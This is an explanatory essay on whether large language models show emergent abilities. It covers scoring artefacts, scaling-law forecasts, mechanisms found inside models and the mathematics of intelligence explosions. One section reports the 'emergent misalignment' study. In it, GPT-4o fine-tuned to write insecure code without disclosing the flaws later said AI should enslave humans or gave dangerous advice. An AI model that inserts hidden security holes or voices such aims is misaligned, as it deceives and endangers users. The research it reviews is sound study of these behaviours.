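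Wei and colleagues anticipated much of the later criticism. They warned that a score that rewards only perfect answers could hide steady improvement. For six tasks, they plotted the cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the right answer. On all six, the loss fell as the small models got larger, even while their scores stayed near chance. They still called the abilities emergent because they could not predict from the loss curves at what size the scores would rise. They also tried scores that give partial credit, and the jumps remained.

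The thresholds differed between models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM's better training data might be one reason. The plots also had few points. GPT-3 had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the plots couldn't show whether a rise in score between those sizes was gradual or abrupt.

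### How a score can create a jump

Emergent abilities are said to be sharp, going from absent to present almost at once, and unpredictable, appearing at model sizes that nobody could foresee. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the way researchers score answers can create both impressions, even if the models improve smoothly. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

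Their argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability p of getting a single token right should therefore rise smoothly too. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model earns a point only if it gets all ten right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the model earns the point with probability p¹⁰.

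| Chance of getting one token right (p) | Tokens right out of ten, on average | Chance of getting all ten right (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

The first model already gets half of each answer right, though someone who sees only the last column would conclude that it can't do the task and the last model can. Longer answers make the rise later and steeper. With 50-token answers, a model with a p of 0.90 succeeds about 0.5 per cent of the time, and one with a p of 0.99 about 60 per cent.

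Small tests make the problem worse. The first model in the table gets about one answer in a thousand completely right, so on a test of 100 questions it would score zero about nine times out of ten. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model can't do the task at all.

Multiple-choice tests create jumps in another way, because the usual score gives a point only if the model puts more probability on the right option than on any other. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.49 still gets no point, but at 0.51 it gets the whole point. The Brier score avoids this by using the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so it changes gradually as the probabilities change.

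In real answers, one wrong token often leads to another, so the chances of getting each token right are not independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but defend assuming independence by arguing that it produces curves much like the published ones.

### The three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the example that had made emergence famous, GPT-3 models multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted only completely correct answers, the ability to get four- or five-digit answers right seemed to appear suddenly. They then scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, and performance improved steadily with model size. When they used the strict score again with more questions, even the smallest model beat chance.

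This is good evidence because only the scoring or the number of questions changed. But the family tested had four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so there could still be an undetected bend in the curve between those two.

For the second test they surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. At most five of its 39 preferred scores ever showed a rise that counted as sudden on a numerical measure. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities on a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under just two scores, the usual multiple-choice score and exact match with the correct answer.

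That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because many BIG-Bench tasks use these two scores and would make up much of any list of tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues had better evidence from LaMDA. When they re-scored its outputs on multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, the sudden gains disappeared.

They also argued that anyone who searches enough curves for a sudden rise will probably find some that arose by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and about ten model families. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their own figures multiply to only 88,000, which is probably still enough to produce some sudden rises by chance.

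The third test used image recognition, where, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a cutoff they had chosen, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They produced a similar jump with handwritten characters by requiring a network to identify every image in a group correctly.

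These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created all the jumps Wei and colleagues found.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argued that jumps can remain under partial credit because some partial-credit scores are themselves abrupt. BLEU, for example, counts the runs of one, two, three and four words that an answer shares with the correct one, and combines the four results so that a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. A perfect three-word answer contains no run of four words, so it can score zero.

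Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, a research institute at his university, that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, he and his co-authors make the weaker claim that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages, and they don't rule out emergent abilities in language models. They couldn't test PaLM, which was private at the time, so they left its jump on Word in Context unexplained.

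### Thresholds that survive a smooth score

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested whether any jumps would remain under better scoring. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared each model's scores on 12 sets of questions with its pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text in general.

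On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, two collections of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, every model performed at the level of guessing until its loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then the scores began to climb. On MMLU, the English exam collection, that level was about 25 per cent, because each question has four options.

Du and colleagues then re-scored the exam questions with two smooth measures, and the threshold remained. One was the probability that a model gave to the right option, and the other was the Brier score, for which lower is better. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75. The models' Brier scores improved before the threshold but got no better than 0.75. This improvement doesn't show knowledge, because a model can approach 0.75 just by guessing less confidently.

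This casts some doubt on Schaeffer and colleagues' conclusion that LaMDA's abilities grew smoothly, which they based on the smooth improvement in its Brier score. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that larger models give less extreme probabilities, so part of the improvement may have come from more cautious guessing.

However, Du and colleagues' results don't support the 2022 view that abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. Scores rise gradually once the loss falls below about 2.2, and models with the same loss get about the same scores regardless of size. A small model can therefore cross the threshold if it trains on enough text. This is partly why Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

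The number 2.2 applies only to these models' training text and the way Du and colleagues divided it into tokens. Du and colleagues also did not re-score the word problems with smooth measures. A word problem takes several steps and only the final answer counts, so the p¹⁰ argument could still explain the threshold on these problems.

A simpler kind of threshold comes from a network's design. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* suggested that a task with many consecutive steps might need a network with many layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) confirms this for an artificial retrieval problem, which a network can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. Its author presents this as a very strong argument against the mirage explanation. The result refutes the idea that every threshold comes from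 scoring, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that in their paper. Because the problem is artificial, the result also doesn't show that arithmetic or exam questions have such a threshold.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of small models' output, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time. If several measures change together, one badly chosen score is unlikely to be the cause. But a change in word choice doesn't show that a model can do something new, so this is only indirect evidence that abilities appear suddenly.

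### Exact success

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the strict score but measured it much more finely. Their method, PassUntil, asks a model the same question until it answers correctly, up to about 100,000 times. If the first correct answer comes on the 20,000th attempt, the estimated success rate is one in 20,000.

Hu and colleagues used PassUntil on models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. The smaller models would have scored zero on an ordinary test, but with PassUntil they measured success rates of around one in 100,000, which rose steadily with model size. One task was to name a film from a row of emoji, a standard example of an emergent ability. They left out films whose titles are common words, such as *It*, because a model could easily produce those by luck.

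So the zeros on the old plots were at least partly a failure of measurement, as Schaeffer and colleagues had argued. But Hu and colleagues rejected the suggestion to switch to smoother scores. People who use a model usually care about exact success, and a smooth score doesn't explain why exact success rises when it does. A payment doesn't arrive if one digit of the account number is wrong, so the last column of the table above matters more to the payer than the middle one. The rise in that column from 0.11 to 0.90 turns a useless system into a fairly reliable one, even if the underlying improvement was smooth.

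Schaeffer and colleagues partly concede this. They accept that the best way to score a model may depend on what people want, and say they know of no study on whether human judgement has thresholds. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that some scientists thought the mirage paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

Hu and colleagues found that on some tasks, success rose faster and faster as models grew, in a way that the usual scaling formula doesn't fit. They call this "accelerated emergence". The rise is still smooth rather than sudden, but applying the usual formula to small models would underestimate how well larger ones perform. They concluded that the acceleration could not be explained by tasks having several steps.

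PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because a guess is right a quarter of the time and lucky guesses hide any small improvement. Hu and colleagues therefore found hidden progress on open-ended tasks, while Du and colleagues used smooth scores to confirm thresholds on multiple-choice exams, so both findings can be correct.

### Luck in training

All of these studies compare models by size or by loss. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compares models that differ only in their random seed, which determines chance features of training such as a network's starting weights. Depending on the seed, performance on the same task could rise smoothly with size or jump. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, grammar tests and artificial problems with longer inputs than the model saw in training.

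Zhao and colleagues attribute the jumps to variation between training runs. At some model sizes, the runs fall into two groups, one that has learned the task and one that has not, with few in between. As models get larger, the share of successful runs rises continuously. The same pattern appeared when they used a continuous loss, so the scoring method can't be the cause.

Suppose every training run ends with a score of either 10 or 90 per cent, and the share of runs reaching 90 per cent at five increasing model sizes is 0, 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent. The average score then rises steadily, from 10 to 18, 34, 58 and 82 per cent. A company that trains one model at each size might see scores of 10, 10, 10, 90 and 90 per cent. The jump is real, since the fourth model can do something the third can't, but the size at which it appeared was partly luck.

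Zhao and colleagues found that the split into two groups can still appear suddenly at a certain size. But this happens well before most runs succeed, so a company that trains only one model at each size would probably miss it.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) describes an earlier result that makes this role for luck less surprising. In 2021 Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen found that changing one starting weight by about 0.0000000001 can affect a network as much as replacing all its starting weights with new random ones.

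Each point on the 2022 plots is a single model. A company would have to train its largest models many times to find out which jumps in ability would happen again, and that would be far too expensive. So when one large model gains an ability that its predecessor lacked, the difference in size may explain less of the gain than it seems to.

### What the experiments settled

Experiments have refuted the strongest reading of the 2022 claim, that small models show no trace of an ability that suddenly appears in large ones. Using finer measurements, researchers found traces in smaller models of GPT-3's arithmetic ability and of the ability to name films from emoji. Du and colleagues also showed that a model doesn't have to be large to cross a threshold if its loss is low enough.

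Experiments have also refuted the strongest form of the mirage claim, that scoring explains every sudden gain. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that if emergent abilities were real, the same task and model family should show emergence under all reasonable scores. Du and colleagues' results on exam questions came close to meeting that standard, because the threshold appeared under all three scores they tried.

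The evidence still supports a more modest version of the emergence claim. On some tasks, models do no better than guessing for a long stretch, even as they improve overall, and then start to get better. On others, exact success goes from rare to routine over a fairly small range of model sizes because the model has to get many small steps right. Neither finding requires a mysterious explanation, and researchers established both by training models and measuring their performance.

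Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under an all-or-nothing score but grows smoothly under a finer one. Further experiments can't answer that, because the results under both scores are already known.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) places the dispute among wider problems with tests of AI. A model may have seen the questions during training, and changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can alter its score considerably. A sudden rise in a score may therefore be weak evidence of ability, whether the score is smooth or strict.

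Havlík thinks the debate about scores and thresholds misses what emergence is. He argues that a network's abilities are emergent because they belong to the network as a whole and nobody can derive them from its individual neurons. This is close to the older, philosophical sense of the word. His claim allows for abilities to appear either suddenly or gradually, so none of these experiments could count against it. Wei and colleagues chose a narrower definition, which is why other researchers could show where it was wrong.

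Most of the evidence comes from small research models or models that are several years old. Leading companies rarely publish how many parameters their current models have or how much computation they used to train them. Outsiders therefore can't plot the abilities of 2026 models against their scale, as researchers did for earlier models in 2022, and only the developers can check whether the newer models gained an ability suddenly.

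## Whether new abilities can be predicted and what counts as emergence inside a model

The experiments on scoring mostly tested whether abilities appear suddenly. Under the 2022 definition, emergent abilities are also ones nobody could have foreseen, which researchers can test by trying to forecast them. Complexity scientists use "emergence" for a change in how a system is organised, whether or not anyone expected it. To apply that meaning to a model, researchers have to look at what changes inside it when it gains an ability.

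### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula for how a language model's loss falls as the model and its training text grow. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early version in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised the form most researchers now use in 2022:

loss = a + b/pᵐ + c/dⁿ

Here p is the number of parameters and d is the number of training tokens. The constant a is a floor on the loss, which stays above zero because no model can predict every next word of a text. The other two terms shrink smoothly as p and d grow. Hoffmann's group estimated m at about 0.34 and n at about 0.28. With those values, ten times as much computing power, divided well between a larger model and more text, removes about 30 per cent of the loss above the floor. Kearns attributes much of the AI investment of the 2020s to faith in these laws.

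Even these forecasts depend on who makes them. Kaplan's group concluded that parameters should grow much faster than training text, which led companies to train several early models on too little text. Hoffmann's group concluded that both should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on a model of 268 million. They varied the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. With four combinations of settings at each size, they found no law, and a team that stopped there could have reported that small models are unpredictable. With 64 combinations they found a rough law, and with 256 an accurate one.

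A scaling law doesn't predict which tasks a model will master, because the loss is an average over all the text. Suppose one token in 100,000 completes a sum, and a larger model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0. The model has learned to add, but this lowers its average loss by only 0.00005. Du and colleagues found that models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities once they reach the same loss, but Lourie and colleagues note that those abilities can still be hard to know in advance. A company may therefore predict its next model's loss accurately without knowing what a model with that loss can do, because no model has reached it yet.

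### Forecasts of task performance

Researchers often forecast a model's score on a task by estimating its loss on the answers from its computing power, then estimating the score from that loss. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) does this for CORE, a set of 22 language tasks, using curves for 17 of them. For one model, the method gives a score of 38.4 per cent, and the actual score was 38.7. This close match is good evidence of predictive ability only if the researchers left that model out when they fitted the curves. The paper also projects how much computing power it would take to match GPT-3, assuming the patterns in small models continue at larger sizes.

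Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, feed a model an expert's worked solution and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still give the crucial steps a high probability when it sees the solution so far. This is similar to the hidden progress that Hu and colleagues found by asking the same question thousands of times. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models on six hard sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on ordinary web text. This is consistent with the finding that equal loss means equal ability, because these models came from different families with different training. In another test, Patel and colleagues predicted scores later in training,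 after up to 18 times as much computation, with about half the error of existing methods.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, forecasts scores directly from the computation used to train a model. It proposes that the negative logarithm of a model's accuracy falls as a power of that computation. If ten times as much computation halves this quantity, a series of models, each trained with ten times the computation of the last, could score 0.03, 1.8, 14, 37, 61 and 78 per cent. Someone who saw only the first two scores would think the ability was missing, but the same smooth formula produces all six.

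Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller training runs, then used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error across 12 benchmarks was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But they fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. In my example series, that rule would discard the first two models. The method can therefore predict how quickly an ability will improve once it has begun to appear, but not when a flat score will start to rise.

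OpenAI made one of the earliest successful forecasts of this kind. Before it finished training GPT-4, it predicted the model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computation. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI also said that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, GPT-4 did well on a task where larger models had been doing steadily worse.

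Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, are more pessimistic. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed the loss predictably on only 18 (39 per cent). On the rest, scores fell as the loss improved, went up and down, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply. They count S-shaped curves as irregular, though Krajewski and colleagues' formula can fit many of these, so the share of tasks that researchers could forecast is probably higher. However, Krajewski and colleagues chose 12 popular benchmarks and trained all their models in much the same way, and small changes of method can greatly alter the results. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell irregularly in one team's experiment but improved smoothly in another's, which offered more answer choices.

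Any forecast from size has two further problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that further training after the main run, such as training to follow instructions, can change a model's scores considerably without adding to the computation in the main run. Training results also depend on luck. Zhao and colleagues replaced the last layer of a small model with random values 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. With some mixtures, some copies learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer and the rest scored almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecaster needs to predict both the chance that a training run succeeds and the score if it does.

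Forecasters can now often predict scores to within a few points when a test exists and models already score above chance on it. They have no proven way to predict when models still scoring at chance will start to do better, and they can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test.

### Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's definition

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a system shows emergence when it becomes organised in a way that allows a shorter description that still predicts what the system does. Surprise alone is not enough, and the change need not be sudden. For example, an engineer can calculate the flow of water through a pipe from the water's pressure and density without following individual molecules. These large-scale quantities "screen off" the molecules, meaning that the molecular details add nothing useful to the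 prediction.

They list five conditions and say that emergence typically involves at least some of them:

- **Scaling.** Adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- **Criticality.** The system changes rapidly into a new organisation, as water does when it freezes.
- **Compression.** The system itself forms a compressed representation and uses it to work better.
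- **Novel bases.** The system finds a new "alphabet" of elements with which it can encode regularities.
- **Generalisation.** What the system learns on one task helps it with different ones.

Emergence is hard to establish in language models because they absorb so much from outside. Krakauer and colleagues contrast "knowledge-out" systems, such as a quartz crystal, in which simple parts produce complex behaviour, with "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains and economies, which extract their complexity from a complex environment. Language models are knowledge-in systems. Their training text may contain so much about the world that a model could come to match it piece by piece, without any compression. Training would then explain the model's good performance, and calling that performance emergent would add nothing. Abrupt improvement is not enough to show emergence either, since a program that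 starts working only when someone adds the last missing instruction also improves abruptly, and nobody calls that emergence. Krakauer and colleagues therefore want evidence from inside the network.

The most discussed example of such evidence is OthelloGPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The network formed an internal representation of the board, which it had never been shown. Krakauer and colleagues accept this as a possible case of compression, but point to a later study that describes the representation as a large "bag of heuristics". They also find only weak evidence that the network uses the representation to choose moves. This second criticism seems too harsh, because when Li's group altered the representation, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

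Their definition has two weaknesses of its own. It requires "at least some" of five conditions, which leaves room for argument about borderline cases. Also, finding a short description counts as evidence, but failing to find one proves little because a better method might succeed.

Krakauer and colleagues also separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence. They describe intelligence as doing "more with less", which means solving many problems with little effort by adapting a few ideas. For example, a physicist who understands why gravity weakens with the square of distance can apply the same idea to light, sound and electric charge. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than people, but it can't adapt its methods to a new purpose or notice that two problems are alike, so it is capable without being intelligent. Its abilities aren't emergent either, because engineers built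 in the methods. Krakauer and colleagues think language models have at best shown emergent capability, and they compare a model to a huge collection of calculators.

Krakauer and colleagues draw their best evidence about humans from experiments in which monkeys and people learned arbitrary pairs of symbols. Training produced a similar pattern of brain activity in both species, but a person could acquire it within minutes from a spoken explanation. They say nobody has shown this in a language model. Researchers could test for this by giving a model one sentence that explains a hidden rule and checking whether its internal activity reorganises in the same way.

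A computer-checked proof of millions of lines that nobody could turn into a readable argument would look more like capability than intelligence in this sense, though any proof gets much longer when a computer has to check every step. The distinction matters less for an intelligence explosion, because Good defined his machine by what it can do, and a machine that designed better machines by brute force would meet his definition.

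### What researchers have found inside models

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described a mechanism that lets a model continue a pattern it has already seen. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs", the mechanism finds the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability of the word that followed it, "Dalloway". It needs two attention heads, which are components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. The first records, for each token, which token came before it. The second, called an induction head, uses that record to find the match and copy what came next.

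Olsson's group studied 34 models. In those with at least two layers, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and their loss curves showed a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed no such change. In small models, removing the induction heads removed most of the ability. For larger models, the evidence was mainly that the heads and the ability appeared together.

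Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested the cause more directly by comparing ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a public family of models with 154 saved copies from each run. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some runs at the smaller sizes never learned it, but at 160 million parameters and above all ten did, usually earlier in training. The probability of the right answer stayed close to zero, then rose abruptly between one saved copy and the next.

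Baherwani and colleagues then took the copy from just before the rise and made up to 16 of its attention heads use their attention patterns from just after it. This alone recovered most of the improvement. The earlier copy could already do the rest of the computation but was not attending to the right parts of the prompt. However, they had chosen the heads by their effect on the same prompt, so the test is better evidence of what held the earlier copy back than of how the network would behave on other prompts.

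In an artificial task, a network that was given a hint from the start about the right places to look learned smoothly and almost at once. So the abruptness without the hint came from how hard it is to find the pattern by trial and error.

Networks can also learn a general rule long after they have memorised their training examples. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported this in 2022 and called it "grokking". They trained small networks on arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. On one division task, a network got nearly every training example right within about a thousand steps, but needed about a million to do as well on examples it hadn't seen.

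In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network had learned to do this kind of addition. It turned each number into an angle, combined the angles using trigonometric identities and read off the answer, like turning a hand round a dial, and it used only a few frequencies to do this. When Nanda's group kept only those frequencies, they found that the method had been improving steadily while the score on unseen examples stayed flat, so anyone who knew what to measure could have predicted the later jump in the score. That jump came after the network had discarded its memorised answers.

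The large models that people use are messier. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, while another works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 must add up to a number ending in 5. Parts of the same machinery were active when the model filled in a table of astronomical measurements, though nobody had asked it to add. But Lindsey's group said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Krakauer and colleagues quote the study on the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers as evidence against compression.

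The table applies the five conditions to these findings.

| Condition | Copying (induction heads) | Clock arithmetic | Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Partly: it needs two layers, and larger models learn it sooner | No: the network stayed the same size | Not tested |
| Criticality | Yes, during training | The score jumped, but the method improved gradually | Not tested |
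| Compression | Yes: two kinds of head explain most of it | Yes: a few frequencies explain almost all of it | Partly |
| Novel bases | Weak evidence | Yes: angles in place of numbers | Yes: features for pairs of final digits |
| Generalisation | Works on sequences the model has never seen | Only to new sums of the same kind | Reused outside explicit arithmetic |

The network that learned clock arithmetic best meets the conditions on compression and novel bases, but it can do only one kind of sum. By Krakauer and colleagues' distinction, it is a calculator, although nobody had to design it.

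### A test of surprise

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result they called "emergent misalignment". They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with code that contains security holes and doesn't mention them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. Afterwards the model sometimes answered unrelated questions by saying that AI should enslave humans or by giving dangerous advice, which the original model almost never did. The retrained model gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and about 6 per cent of the time on a longer list they had fixed in advance.

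Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the context mattered as well as the code.

Experts surveyed before publication had not expected this result, according to a follow-up paper by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues. Such records of surprise are rare. Most claims that nobody foresaw an ability are based on the lack of a written forecast, so it is hard to know whether anyone tried to predict it.

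Within months, Turner and Soligo's group had produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. It appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters, so it is not limited to large models. They also found a single direction in a model's internal activity that accounted for much of the bad behaviour. Removing that direction also largely eliminated the behaviour in models trained on different bad advice.

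Researchers now had a short description that predicted what the models would do, and it held across several kinds of training data. This made the result less surprising but a better fit for Krakauer and colleagues' definition. It remains unclear when the new organisation formed. Human writing contains many villains, so the models may have learned a general representation of harmful characters in their original training, which the extra examples only strengthened. In that case, any emergence happened long before the surprising behaviour appeared.

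### Whether "emergent" is a label for ignorance

The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that emergence reflects how much people know at a given time rather than a property of things, so a phenomenon that is emergent under today's theories may not be under tomorrow's. This fits the 2022 definition well, since GPT-3's arithmetic was emergent for people who counted only exact answers on small tests, but not once others measured it more finely. Campolo and Crawford's analysis suggests that the label can also be convenient for a company that wants to avoid blame.

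Havlík replies that the ignorance comes from the networks themselves, because their abilities belong to the whole network and not to any single neuron. This is true, but it applies to everything a network does, including its mistakes, so it can't distinguish emergent abilities from ordinary ones. He also claims that predicting when an ability will appear is practically impossible, which is too strong given what Nanda's group could measure.

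McKenzie offers a better reply by comparing AI with physics. He writes that physicists have mostly discovered new states of matter by accident, even though they understand those materials far better than anyone understands language models. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found in 1911 that mercury loses all electrical resistance near absolute zero, and nobody could explain it until 1957. Physicists still call superconductivity emergent because it is a property of the electrons collectively, not of any single electron, so "emergent" doesn't just mean "unexplained".

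The objection therefore holds when "emergent" means unpredictable, but not when the word is used as Krakauer and colleagues use it. Whether an ability is unpredictable depends on what forecasters know, which can change. Krakauer and colleagues instead make a positive claim about a mechanism that other researchers can look for and test.

### How to settle a disputed case

Two researchers who disagree about whether an ability is emergent could settle most of the dispute with one experiment, provided that they first agree on the task and the score. They would train at least ten models at each of several sizes, varying only the random seed within each size, and save copies throughout training. Forecasters would see only the smaller models and, before anyone trained the next size, would write down what share of its runs will succeed and how well the successful ones will score.

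A separate team would then look inside a successful model for a compact mechanism. Copying the mechanism into a model that lacks the ability would have to bring it out, and removing the mechanism from a model that has the ability would have to destroy it. The mechanism would also have to work on problems unlike those in training.

| | The mechanism passes | No mechanism passes |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right | Emergent in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, but predictable | No evidence of emergence in either sense |
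| The forecast is wrong | Emergent in both senses | A surprise, with no evidence yet of a new organisation |

Researchers can afford to train a model repeatedly when it has up to a few hundred million parameters, as they did with the Pythia models. Nobody will train a leading model ten times to test predictions, but companies usually save copies of a large model during training. A company could give outsiders the early copies and ask them to predict in writing what the later ones will be able to do.

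## What is supposed to explode and whether the mathematics leads to a singularity

Unlike a claim of emergence, which concerns particular models and a particular task, the claim that intelligence will explode concerns a quantity that speeds up its own growth. Testing it therefore takes an equation as well as a measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, works through the candidate equations in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He concludes that a mathematical singularity is harder to reach than recent models suggest, but that AI progress could become dangerously fast without one.

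### One equation, three outcomes

Most models of self-improving AI use some form of a growth equation in which an exponent p determines how a quantity A grows. If p is below 1, A's percentage growth rate falls as A rises. If p is 1, the rate stays the same and A grows exponentially. If p is above 1, the rate rises with A, so each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, and A becomes infinite on a definite date.

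In the table, A starts at 1 and grows by 10 per cent a year at first.

| Growth exponent p | A after 10 years | A after 20 years | A after 50 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 12 | Never |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 | Never |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1,024 | 100 years |
| 2 | Infinite | – | – | 10 years |

The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out the same pattern in a short note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). Lowering the exponent towards 1 delays the singularity but never removes it. An exponent of 1.01 would put it 1,000 years away in this example. Data may not settle the matter, because the rows for 1 and 1.1 differ by only about 5 per cent after ten years and, as Ord points out, measurements of AI are much rougher than that.

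Ord takes the usual explanation of the exponent from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding ideas hold research back. Suppose doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2 to the power 0.6, and each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2 to the power 0.5. With a fixed human staff, the exponent is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the percentage growth rate falls over time. If AI systems do all the research, the workforce equals the available computing power multiplied by software efficiency, A. Doubling A then also doubles the workforce, so the exponent becomes 1 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and the model has a singularity.

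In this model, the returns to research effort, r, are the ratio of the two powers, 0.6 divided by 0.5, or 1.2. The exponent is a different number from r, though both are always on the same side of 1, and Ord confusingly writes r for the exponent. Whether the real r is above 1 is an empirical question.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In Jones's kind of model, anything that grows faster than exponentially reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that this comes from making growth depend on a power of A and is not true of self-improvement in general. Suppose A grows at a rate of A times the logarithm of A. Its percentage growth rate is then the logarithm of A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential curve. But the logarithm itself only grows exponentially, so both it and A are finite on every date. If A starts at 10 and its number of zeros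 doubles every year, it is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. After ten years it has 1,024 zeros but is still finite.

The reason is how quickly the doubling times shrink. When p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never exceeds 2. When A grows at a rate of A times log A, the tenth doubling takes about a tenth of a suitable unit of time and the hundredth about a hundredth. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on eventually exceeds any number, though it needs more than 12,000 terms to reach 10. Ord's general test is to add up the time A needs for each small gain as it grows without limit. There is a singularity only if the total is finite.

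Moravec had found this case too, and also that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back. Ray Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the technological singularity, discussed these equations with Moravec and Vinge in 2003. He did not expect a mathematical singularity and preferred the version with A times log A, because he doubted that anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

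Ord thinks growth of this kind is possible. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the others publish more, output per researcher might rise with the logarithm of their number. But even a little duplicated work would push growth below this level. He would treat the case as a curiosity if these equations described AI research properly, but they don't, because they assume every improvement feeds back into research instantly.

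### Generation time

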